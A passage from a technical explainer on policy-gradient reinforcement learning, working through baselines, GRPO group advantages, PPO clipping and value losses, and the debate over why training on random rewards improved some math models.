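The return also excludes anything that happens after the episode ends. In OpenAI's reward-to-go code, a loop runs backward through the rewards recorded during the episode, and the sum for the final action contains only that action's own reward. Later events therefore have a weight of exactly zero, whereas discounting multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed factor for each further step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a delay of 50 steps reduces the weight to about 0.005.

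The score depends on how the parameter affects the choice of action, not on which later outcomes training counts in the return, so leaving later outcomes out does not make any score zero. The table shows the update to c after the policy samples action 1, with a = c = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1.

| x | Reward for action 1 | Score for c | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
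| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

When x = 1, a reward of 1 for action 1 raises c even though the return contains no post-episode outcome. The increase would be the same if someone shut down the environment right after the reward and the later benefits of action 1 never occurred. When x = −1, action 1 is worse for what comes later, and rewarding it lowers c. Rewards within the episode can therefore push c in either direction, depending on whether they go to the action that is better for what comes later. Every rewarded sample raises c if training rewards action 1 where x = 1 and action 0 where x = −1, and lowers c if training rewards the opposite actions.

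In the last row, c affects the action and the action affects later outcomes, but the update is zero because the return is zero. A different reward would be enough to change c here, but no reward could change it in the first row.

The cutoff depends on what the return includes, not on when the model stops acting. If a developer waits a week to see whether a model's code causes failures and uses the result as the reward, the return includes that week's failures. An evaluator can also reward an action immediately for its predicted effects. The return then includes the prediction, and the update is the same whether or not the prediction proves correct.

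## Sampling noise and baselines: zero on average is not zero on each update

The average REINFORCE update to a reward-neutral parameter is zero, but a single sample usually moves the parameter. Over a long run these moves can add up to a large change.

### A random walk in the small model

Take the two-parameter policy with x = 1 in every training context and a reward of 1 for either action. Start at a = c = 0, and suppose that after each step something resets a to −c, so that the probability of action 1 stays at one half. With a learning rate of 0.01, sampling action 1 changes c by

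0.01 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.005

and sampling action 0 changes it by −0.005. The two are equally likely, so the average change is zero, but c moves on every sample. The steps are independent, so their variances add, and after n samples the standard deviation of the total change is 0.005·√n. After 10,000 samples it is 0.5.

A change of this size matters in deployment. At x = 3 the logit is a + 3c, so the probability of action 1 goes from 50% to 73% if c = 0.5 and a = −0.5, and to 27% if the signs are reversed. No reward favored either change.

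If nothing resets a, the steps become unequal but the average change is still zero. At p = 0.9, action 1 raises c by 0.001 and action 0 lowers it by 0.009, but action 1 is nine times as likely.

A real difference in reward eventually outweighs the noise, because its effect grows with n and the noise only with √n. Suppose action 1 earned 1.02 instead of 1, with the probability still at one half. The average change in c after 10,000 samples would be 0.5, about the same as the noise. After a million samples it would be 50, against noise of about 5. Larger batches also help. If training averages 100 samples into each step at the same learning rate, 10,000 samples produce only 100 steps, and the noise in c falls from 0.5 to 0.005. (Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each step, change these figures.)

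### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward removes this random walk. The advantage is then 1 − 1 = 0 for both actions, so every update is zero.

A baseline does not change the average update as long as it does not depend on the sampled action. Write S for the score, which averages to zero in any state, as in the proof for the reward-to-go form. For a baseline b,

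E[(R − b)·S] = E[R·S] − b·E[S] = E[R·S]

The baseline can depend on the state, the time step or the earlier part of the episode, as Stanford University's notes explain, but not on the action. If it equaled the reward of the action just sampled, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing, even if one action had a far higher reward than another.

The proof also assumes that the actions come from the current policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that when they come from a different policy, the choice of baseline can change the expected update. Suppose both actions earn 1 and the current policy has p = 0.5, but the samples come from an older policy that chose action 1 with probability 0.8. Without a correction for the mismatch, the average score for a is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Training then raises a with no baseline, leaves it unchanged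 on average with a baseline of 1, and lowers it with a baseline of 2.

Some noise remains with any baseline. Let x be 1 in half the contexts and −1 in the other half, with a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, and let a = c = 0. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, c rises by 0.0025 where x = 1 and falls by 0.0025 where x = −1, whichever action the policy samples. These changes average to zero, but c still moves on every update unless the batch contains equal numbers of the two kinds of context.

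### Equal variance, different learning

Developers mainly use baselines to reduce variance. The constant baseline that minimizes the variance of a parameter's update is

b* = E[R·S²] / E[S²]

This is an average of the returns that gives more weight to samples with large scores, so it generally differs from the plain average return. It requires computing the size of each sample's gradient, which *DORA* (2026) describes as generally impractical for models that generate sequences.

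The next table shows updates to a, before multiplying by the learning rate, when p = 0.9, action 1 has reward 1 and action 0 has reward 0.

| Baseline | Update after action 1 | Update after action 0 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| −0.7 | 0.17 | −0.63 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The minimum-variance baseline is 0.1. The average return, 0.9, is a much more common baseline, but here it gives noisier updates than no baseline. Baselines of 0.9 and −0.7 give updates with the same average and variance, but with 0.9, sampling either action raises a, while with −0.7, sampling the worse action lowers a and makes the policy more likely to pick that action again.

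Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this difference can decide what a policy learns. They mostly studied natural policy gradient. For a simple softmax policy, this variant divides the advantage by the probability of the sampled action, so rare actions cause large steps. Their policy chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance value, which give the same variance. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action. With the lower one, the policies quickly became nearly deterministic, and some settled on the action worth 0.7. Chung and colleagues call this behavior "committal" because a low baseline reinforces almost any action the policy samples.

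Even the minimum-variance baseline can fail this way. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with that baseline can converge to a worse action with positive probability in a three-action problem, while a baseline between the best and second-best rewards has higher variance but always leads to the best action. They saw a similar pattern in a simulated grid of four rooms, where policies trained with low baselines tended to get stuck before reaching the most valuable goal. However, they proved that ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the better action in a two-action problem, though in experiments a negative baseline could leave it near the worse one for a long time.

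*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) attributes the benefit of using the expected return as a baseline in natural policy gradient to less aggressive updates. Lower variance cannot explain the benefit, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

### A bound with two factors

Because a baseline does not change the average, the expected return R̄ can serve as one in the formula for the gradient:

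∂J/∂θ = E[(R − R̄)·S]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that |E[X·Y]| is at most √E[X²] times √E[Y²]. Applying it here gives

|∂J/∂θ| ≤ SD(R) · √E[S²]

The expected gradient for a parameter is therefore at most the standard deviation of the return times the root mean square of the score S. For an episode with several actions, S is the sum of their scores.

The gradient is zero if either factor is zero. If the policy does not depend on a parameter, the second factor is zero for that parameter only. The first factor is zero when every sampled output would earn the same return, which makes the gradient zero for every parameter. On individual samples, a zero score makes the update zero with any baseline, but equal returns do so only if the baseline equals the shared return. In the random walk above, c moved even though the first factor was zero.

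When p = 0.9 and only action 1 earns a reward, both factors for a are 0.3, and their product, 0.09, equals the average in the table. At p = 0.999, the product falls to about 0.001. A nearly deterministic policy therefore learns slowly, even if it almost always picks the wrong action.

The gradient can also be zero when neither factor is. Because the score averages to zero, the gradient equals the product of the two factors and the correlation between return and score. For example, if x is 1 or −1 equally often and a = c = 0, both factors for c are 0.5, but the correlation is zero because the score has opposite signs in the two kinds of context.

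### Inputs whose outputs all earn about the same

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this type for a single input to a language model. With rewards between −1 and 1, the length of the gradient of the expected reward V is at most

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6·L·γ·SD(R)^(2/3)

where L is the number of output tokens and γ is the largest rate at which the logits can respond to the parameters. The bound does not contain the expected reward, so an input on which the model does badly can have almost no gradient. Their power of 2/3 is not the tightest possible. The score of one token is never longer than √2·γ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives √2·L·γ·SD(R), which is smaller for every spread that these rewards allow.

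To see how common such inputs were, they tested pretrained GPT-2 and T5-base models on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had a reward spread near zero and a low average reward. These inputs were more common in datasets that were very different from the pretraining text. In ToTTo, for example, the task is to describe a table in a sentence, but the pretrained model often continued the input instead, so all its outputs scored about equally badly.

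Reinforcement learning changed rewards less for inputs with a small initial reward spread than for other inputs. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between an input's initial reward spread and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On a dataset of movie reviews, where most inputs with a small spread already had high rewards, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

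These results could be due to poor exploration, since the model might never have sampled a good output. To test this, Razin and colleagues ran experiments on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several random labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set, so almost all of the model's likely outputs earned −1. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/SD² for reinforcement learning but only with the logarithm of 1/SD for supervised fine-tuning.

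Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not help. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when it followed supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with only 40% of the steps and 1% of the labeled inputs still led to 96% of the reward reached after full fine-tuning. The models in these experiments were small even for 2023, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extended the bound to training with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

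### GRPO's group baseline

Training systems for language models now take baselines from several sources. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) lists other responses to the same prompt, a learned estimate of the expected return, and running statistics for each prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, uses the first of these. It samples a group of G responses to a prompt and gives response i the advantage

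Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The group mean includes the reward of the response it is compared with, so it is not strictly independent of the action. But *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean is the same as subtracting the mean reward of the other responses and multiplying the result by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In a group of eight, including the response's own reward only shrinks the update by an eighth.

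Dividing by the standard deviation changes the step size and also gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. In the limit of large groups, GRPO increases 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p, so a small gain on a prompt with a 5% success rate counts more than twice as much as the same gain on a prompt with a 50% success rate. *Olmo 3* (2025) leaves out the division for this reason.

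If every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantage formula gives 0/0. Training code avoids this by adding a small number to the denominator or, as in *TRCA* (2026), by defining the advantage as 0. Either way, the group produces no policy update to any parameter, including those that strongly affect the outputs.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick write the average update from one group, when the samples come from the current policy, as

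σ·(s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average scores of the correct and wrong responses. In the small model, if action 1 is correct, s̄₊ − s̄₋ is 1 for a and x for c. With two correct responses out of eight, the update before the learning rate is 0.433 for a and 0.433·x for c. When x = 0, c gets no update from any group. When all eight responses agree, neither parameter gets an update.

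Groups in which every response gets the same reward are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the G responses in a group are all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is under 1% when p = 0.5 but 43% when p = 0.9. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 math problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, compared with 17% of groups of 64. In GRPO runs with groups of eight, *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) found that only about 34% of responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model belonged to groups with mixed rewards, compared with 44% to 49% for two larger models.

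A group with equal rewards can still change the weights if the objective includes terms that do not depend on reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six classes by reward variance and measured the gradients separately. The gradient from the reward increased with the variance, while the gradient from the penalty and the entropy bonus was about the same in every class. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect after training on 190 math problems that a model had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

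### Replacing, reusing and filtering equal-reward groups

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and academic partners, popularized dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step after DAPO's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. This comparison does not measure how much dynamic sampling would have helped without the other changes.

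Discarding the groups does not remove any policy gradient, since their contribution was already zero. It can change the scale of the update if the loss is then averaged over fewer responses. The larger benefit comes from replacing them with groups that give a signal. Olmo 3's training also refills batches. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested removal without refilling and still found better performance late in training than when the groups counted towards the batch.

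Refilling requires more sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure on a prompt with success rate p takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average, or about 10 when p = 0.1. At p = 0.01 it would take about 100. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trained a model to judge image quality, and in 16% of its GRPO groups all responses had equal rewards. Dynamic sampling removed these groups and improved accuracy slightly, but it needed 1.87 times as many responses and raised the time per epoch from 0.81 to 1.13 hours, and *MR-IQA-2* went back to plain GRPO.

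Other methods try to avoid generating these groups. *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each candidate prompt before training and keeping the prompt only if their rewards differed. This filter removed 74% of the mathematical reasoning samples. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes GRESO, which uses rewards from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts will give equal rewards. The paper's own method stops some groups partway through their responses.

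Filtering also affects which problems the model learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards most groups from the hardest prompts, where more attempts might have found a correct answer. It varies the number of attempts per prompt instead. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one response in an all-wrong group with an earlier correct response when one is available. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) uses a prior estimate of the success rate to give even uniform groups a nonzero advantage. This produced better scores than plain GRPO and gradients about 1.5 times as large.

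*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead criticizes dynamic sampling for strengthening the penalty on wrong answers more than the reward for correct ones. With a 5% success rate and groups of eight, only about 30% of wrong answers are in mixed groups. Keeping only those groups therefore multiplies their average penalty by about 3.3, while the average advantage of a correct answer hardly changes. But correct answers also make up a larger share of the remaining responses, and the advantages in each group still sum to zero, so penalties do not outweigh rewards in the batch as a whole.

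### When rewards differ only by chance

A group baseline stops the random walk in c when both actions always earn 1, because every group then has equal rewards. The walk can continue if rewards are random. Suppose each response earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the model writes. The expected reward is 0.5 for every output, so the expected gradient is zero for all parameters. But a group of eight has mixed rewards 99.2% of the time, and each mixed group can change any parameter that affects the outputs, while an output-inert parameter still gets no update.

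Checker errors have a similar effect on groups whose rewards would otherwise be equal. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) added noise to the rewards for grade-school math problems. At the end of training, 22% of groups had mixed rewards without noise, compared with 50% at a noise level of 0.05 and 69% at 0.15. A filter that tests only whether rewards differ would keep these groups, even though some of the differences come from checking errors. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which trained robot policies, describes a control condition that added random scores to the reward. Groups in which every attempt had the same outcome then nearly always passed the filter, but their advantages came only from the random scores.

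Researchers have also trained language models on entirely random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes one test in which each answer earns 1 with probability 0.5, whether or not it is correct. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting results from such training, including large gains by Qwen-Math models on a mathematics benchmark. One proposed explanation for the gains is that the models had already seen the benchmark's problems and training reinforced memorized answers. Another is that clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, makes the average update nonzero.

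## PPO: clipping, penalties and the value function

REINFORCE needs new samples for every update because its derivation assumes that the actions come from the current policy. Stanford University's slides list this as one of the method's main drawbacks. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes several updates from each batch of samples. The policy part of its objective still gives no update to a parameter whose score is zero, but PPO also trains an estimate of future reward, and that training can change parameters that have no effect on the policy.

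### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the current policy π with the policy π_old that produced the samples, using the ratio

ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

For a sampled action with advantage A, PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. A typical value of ε is 0.2.

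Without clipping, the objective for the sample is just ρ·A. Training treats π_old and A as constants, so the derivative is

∂(ρ·A)/∂θ = ρ·A·∂ln π(a|s)/∂θ

The gradient of the unclipped term is the ratio times the advantage times the score. The ratio is finite because π_old gave the sampled action a nonzero probability, so a score of zero makes the product zero. In the first minibatch after sampling, the current policy is still π_old, so the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the advantage times the score, as in REINFORCE with a baseline.

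The ratio also corrects for the mismatch between the two policies. In the earlier example, where the older policy chose action 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, the uncorrected average score for a was 0.3. With ratios of 0.625 for action 1 and 2.5 for action 0, it becomes

0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0

A constant added to every reward therefore has no average effect, provided that nothing clips the ratios.

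### When clipping removes a gradient

Clipping makes a sample's gradient zero in two of six cases:

| Advantage | ρ below 1 − ε | ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | ρ above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | ρ·A·score | ρ·A·score | 0 |
| negative | 0 | ρ·A·score | ρ·A·score |

If the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1 + ε, the minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the sample contributes no gradient. If the ratio is below 1 − ε, the minimum is ρ·A, and the sample can still push the action's probability back up. When the advantage is negative, the sample contributes no gradient if the ratio is below 1 − ε, but can still push the probability back down if the ratio is above 1 + ε.

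In the small model, let a = c = 0, so the old policy picks action 1 half the time. Suppose it samples action 1 with an advantage of 1, and PPO repeatedly updates on this one sample with ε = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.5.

| x | Update | Ratio before the update | Change in a | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | second | 1.245 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | first | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
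| 0 | second | 1.124 | +0.246 | 0 |
| 0 | third | 1.243 | 0 | 0 |

When x = 1, clipping stops both parameters after one update, because it removes a clipped sample's gradient for every parameter. Both can move again once the policy collects new samples, which resets the ratio to 1. When x = 0, c is inert, so its gradient is zero on every sample. It gets no update before or after clipping begins, and new samples would not change this.

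The ratio in this example passes 1.2 before clipping takes effect. Clipping does not cap the ratio, so updates from other samples can push it further. A sample of the same action with a negative advantage would still have a gradient. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 1.245, the next update would lower both a and c by 0.235 when x = 1.

Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. The latter average was negative because the unclipped method did much worse than the initial random policy on one task.

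### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Schulman and colleagues also tried replacing clipping with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The best version scored 0.74. Developers training language models often add a KL penalty that compares the policy with a fixed reference, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The GRPO objective in *Reasoning or Memorization?* contains both this penalty and clipping. Some objectives also include a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly.

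In a single context, with Sₖ as the score of output k, the derivatives of these two quantities are

∂KL/∂θ = Σₖ π(k)·ln[π(k)/π_ref(k)]·Sₖ

∂H/∂θ = −Σₖ π(k)·ln π(k)·Sₖ

Every term includes a score, so neither quantity gives any gradient to a parameter that is output-inert in the contexts where training computes that quantity. If a developer computed the penalty on additional text, the parameter would have to be inert there too for the penalty to give it no gradient.

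An entropy bonus or KL penalty can still change a reward-neutral parameter, which affects the action probabilities but not the expected reward. Suppose x = 1, a = 0, c = 2 and both actions earn the same reward. The derivative of the entropy with respect to c is about −0.21, so an entropy bonus lowers c and weakens the policy's preference between the actions. A KL penalty has the same effect if the reference policy has a = c = 0. If the reference has a = 0 and c = 2, the penalty instead helps keep c at 2 by counteracting random changes.

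### The value function

PPO usually estimates advantages with a value function V(s), which predicts the return from a given state. Training fits this function by reducing the squared error (V(s) − V_target)². If the policy and the value function share a network, the combined objective is

policy objective − k₁·(V(s) − V_target)² + k₂·entropy

where k₁ and k₂ set the weights of the added terms. The value term contributes

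−2·k₁·(V(s) − V_target)·∂V(s)/∂θ

to the gradient for θ. This expression contains no score, so a parameter can get an update from the value loss even if no output probability depends on it.

For example, suppose x = 0 throughout training and the network estimates the value as b + c, where b is another parameter. With b = 0 and c = 2, the estimate is 2. If the target is 1, k₁ is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first update lowers c by 0.1. Further updates bring b to −0.5 and c to 1.5, where the estimate equals the target.

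The change in c does not affect the policy in training, because x is still 0. But in deployment at x = 3, if a is still 0, it lowers the probability of action 1 from 99.75% to 98.9%. With a target of 3, the value loss would have raised c instead. The direction of the change depends on how c enters the value estimate, not on whether the later outcomes that c makes more likely are good or bad.

Separate networks for the policy and the value function prevent this effect, and Schulman and colleagues used them in their robot experiments. GRPO also avoids it because its group baseline replaces the value function.

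### Bootstrapping when an episode is cut short

Training code often stops collecting data before an episode ends. Schulman and colleagues describe running the policy for T steps, where T is much smaller than the length of the episode, and then updating. To account for the missing rewards, the code adds an estimate of them, which is known as bootstrapping. The advantage of the action at step t is then

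Aₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(T−t−1)·r_(T−1) + γ^(T−t)·V(s_T) − V(sₜ)

where γ is the discount factor and V(s_T) is the estimated return after the cutoff.

Suppose the last action before the cutoff earns no reward but leads to a state with an estimated value of 10. If γ = 0.9 and the value of the state before the action was 5, the advantage is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, and training makes the action more likely. If the code treated the cutoff as the real end of the episode, it would set the final value to zero, so the advantage would be −5 and training would make the same action less likely.

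The value function can learn about later rewards from segments that begin after the cutoff. Its targets can also include estimates from still later states, so even with short segments, a reward can affect the updates for actions taken many segments earlier. An outcome after the cutoff is therefore a post-episode outcome only if it cannot affect the gradient through these estimates either.

Schulman and colleagues also describe a version that uses value estimates within the segment. It defines the one-step error

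δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds up the current and later errors, multiplying by γλ for each further step. With λ = 1, this equals the formula above. With λ = 0, only δₜ remains, so rewards after the current step count only through the estimated value of the next state. The choice of λ changes the advantage but not the score, so an inert parameter gets no update from the policy objective in either case.

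### Training on random rewards

Training with random rewards tests the claim that an uninformative reward gives an average update of zero. If the claim holds in practice, individual runs may drift, but average performance should stay about the same.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a large gain instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized model, with GRPO on a set of math problems, sampling 16 responses per problem. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, either of which could also have produced a gradient. Each response received a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. After 300 steps, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers gave a gain of 29.1 points.

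They also tested rewards for using the required answer format (+13.8 points) and for matching a wrong answer the model often gave (+24.1). These rewards depend on the response, so their expected gradients need not be zero. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, points out that only the random reward gives advantages independent of what the model wrote.

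Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 led to similar final gains at different speeds. At 0.001, fewer than 2% of groups would have mixed rewards, so most groups gave no update. At 0, all rewards were equal, so every gradient was zero and performance did not change.

The gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the model's training data was collected.

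Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to "code reasoning", in which the model writes Python code as part of its solution but cannot run it. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500 used code reasoning. These responses were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" increased its accuracy by 15 points, so a change in style could bring out an ability the model already had.

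### The proposed clipping bias

An increase in code reasoning explains why the policy's accuracy could improve, but not why random rewards would cause that increase. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping caused it.

A random reward makes the advantage independent of the response, with an average of zero. Without clipping, positive and negative advantages therefore cancel. Clipping breaks this balance, because it removes only positive advantages when the ratio is high and only negative ones when it is low. Let μ be the average size of the positive part of the advantage, counting negative advantages as zero. The expected gradient at a token with ratio ρ is then

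- +μ·∂ρ/∂θ if ρ is below 1 − ε
- 0 if ρ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε
- −μ·∂ρ/∂θ if ρ is above 1 + ε

The average update moves the ratio back towards the clipping range. In the earlier example with x = 1 and a ratio of 1.245, suppose the advantage is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The gradient is zero when the advantage is positive and −0.47 when it is negative, so the average for both a and c is −0.235. When x = 0, the average for c is still zero, because ∂ρ/∂θ equals the ratio times the score, and the score for c is zero. Clipping can therefore produce a nonzero average update for a reward-neutral parameter, but not for an output-inert one.

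Shao and colleagues argued that this push favors outputs that were already likely. If a token's old probability is 0.85 and ε is 0.2, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never pushes this token down, but it can push it up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has a range of only 0.016 to 0.024, so even a small increase can trigger a push back down. Over many updates, this would concentrate probability on the model's existing behaviors, such as code reasoning.

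To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in the code and, in other runs, changed the batch sizes so that each set of samples gave only one update and the ratio stayed at 1. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping but stayed about the same without it. Without clipping, accuracy did not improve robustly over 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the revised abstract from February 2026 presents clipping bias as the explanation.

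### Disagreement over the explanation

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same model. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, stay closer to the true policy gradient. RLOO is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other responses as its baseline, and REBEL approximates a natural policy gradient. Performance with both stayed flat under random rewards and improved under correct ones. PPO and GRPO sometimes changed performance considerably under random rewards, but not always for the better. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

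Oertell and colleagues also tested a choice between two actions with equal expected rewards. GRPO tended to favor the initially more likely action, while REINFORCE did not. The task involves no mathematical reasoning or memorized answers, so this result supports the idea that the algorithm can introduce a bias. Oertell and colleagues suggest that either clipping or GRPO's division by the standard deviation could cause such effects. With random rewards, however, the division leaves the average advantage at zero, so it cannot explain a bias on its own.

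*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes the role of clipping in the accuracy gains. In repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The paper also calculates that, with typical settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The size comparison is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, so its total over n independent samples grows only with √n, while a consistent bias grows with n. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise per sample would therefore match the total noise after about 300 samples. The calculation also gives only an upper limit on the correction's size and does not show whether the correction pushes consistently in one direction.

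The same paper found that the policy's entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. This result supports Shao and colleagues' claim that clipping concentrates the model's outputs, but not their claim that the concentration reliably improves accuracy. Entropy can change even when the average update is zero, because probabilities are not linear in the parameters. If p = 0.9 in the small model, raising or lowering the logit by 0.5 with equal probability leaves the average logit unchanged but lowers the average p to about 0.891.

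*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because their correct responses lose less of the advantage they should have received. If n of G responses are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G. With 12 correct responses out of 16, this is 3. But accurate rewards would also give those 12 responses a total advantage of 3, before dividing by the standard deviation, so random rewards leave them with an average advantage of zero. The formula can help explain why strong models have steadier training, but not why they would improve.

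Contamination is another possible explanation for the gains. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers inside the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

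Contamination could explain why a shift towards familiar responses raises the score, but not what causes the shift under random rewards, so it is compatible with clipping bias. Contamination also may not account for every gain. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a Llama model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. However, the paper acknowledges that the models this one was derived from also showed signs of contamination. A smaller Qwen-Math model that may have been contaminated improved less.

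*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

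## Actions the model never tries and contexts it never meets

Reinforcement learning scores only what the model does in the contexts that occur in training. A behavior can go unscored because the model meets the context but never samples the action, or because the context never occurs. An action that is merely rare has a small but nonzero expected gradient, while the objective has no term for a context that is absent from training.

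A formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) covers both situations. Take a softmax policy with a separate logit z(s, b) for every action b in every context s. Apart from a constant that depends on the discount factor, the gradient of the expected return is

∂J/∂z(s, b) = d(s)·p(b|s)·A(s, b)

Here d(s) is the share of the policy's visits that go to context s, p(b|s) is the probability of action b in s, and A(s, b) is the advantage of b over the policy's expected return in s.

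| Situation | Share of visits | Probability of b | Advantage of b | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common action, common context | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| rare action, common context | 1 | 0.000001 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| common action, rare context | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| absent context, good action | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| absent context, bad action | 0 | 0.1 | −10 | 0 |

### The gradient on an untried action

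Within one context, write p_b for the probability of action b. By the softmax formula for the score, b's logit has a score of 1 − p_b if the policy samples b and −p_b otherwise. With a learning rate α and an advantage A for the sampled action, the updates are therefore

Δz_b = α·A·(1 − p_b) if the policy samples b

Δz_b = −α·A·p_b if it samples another action

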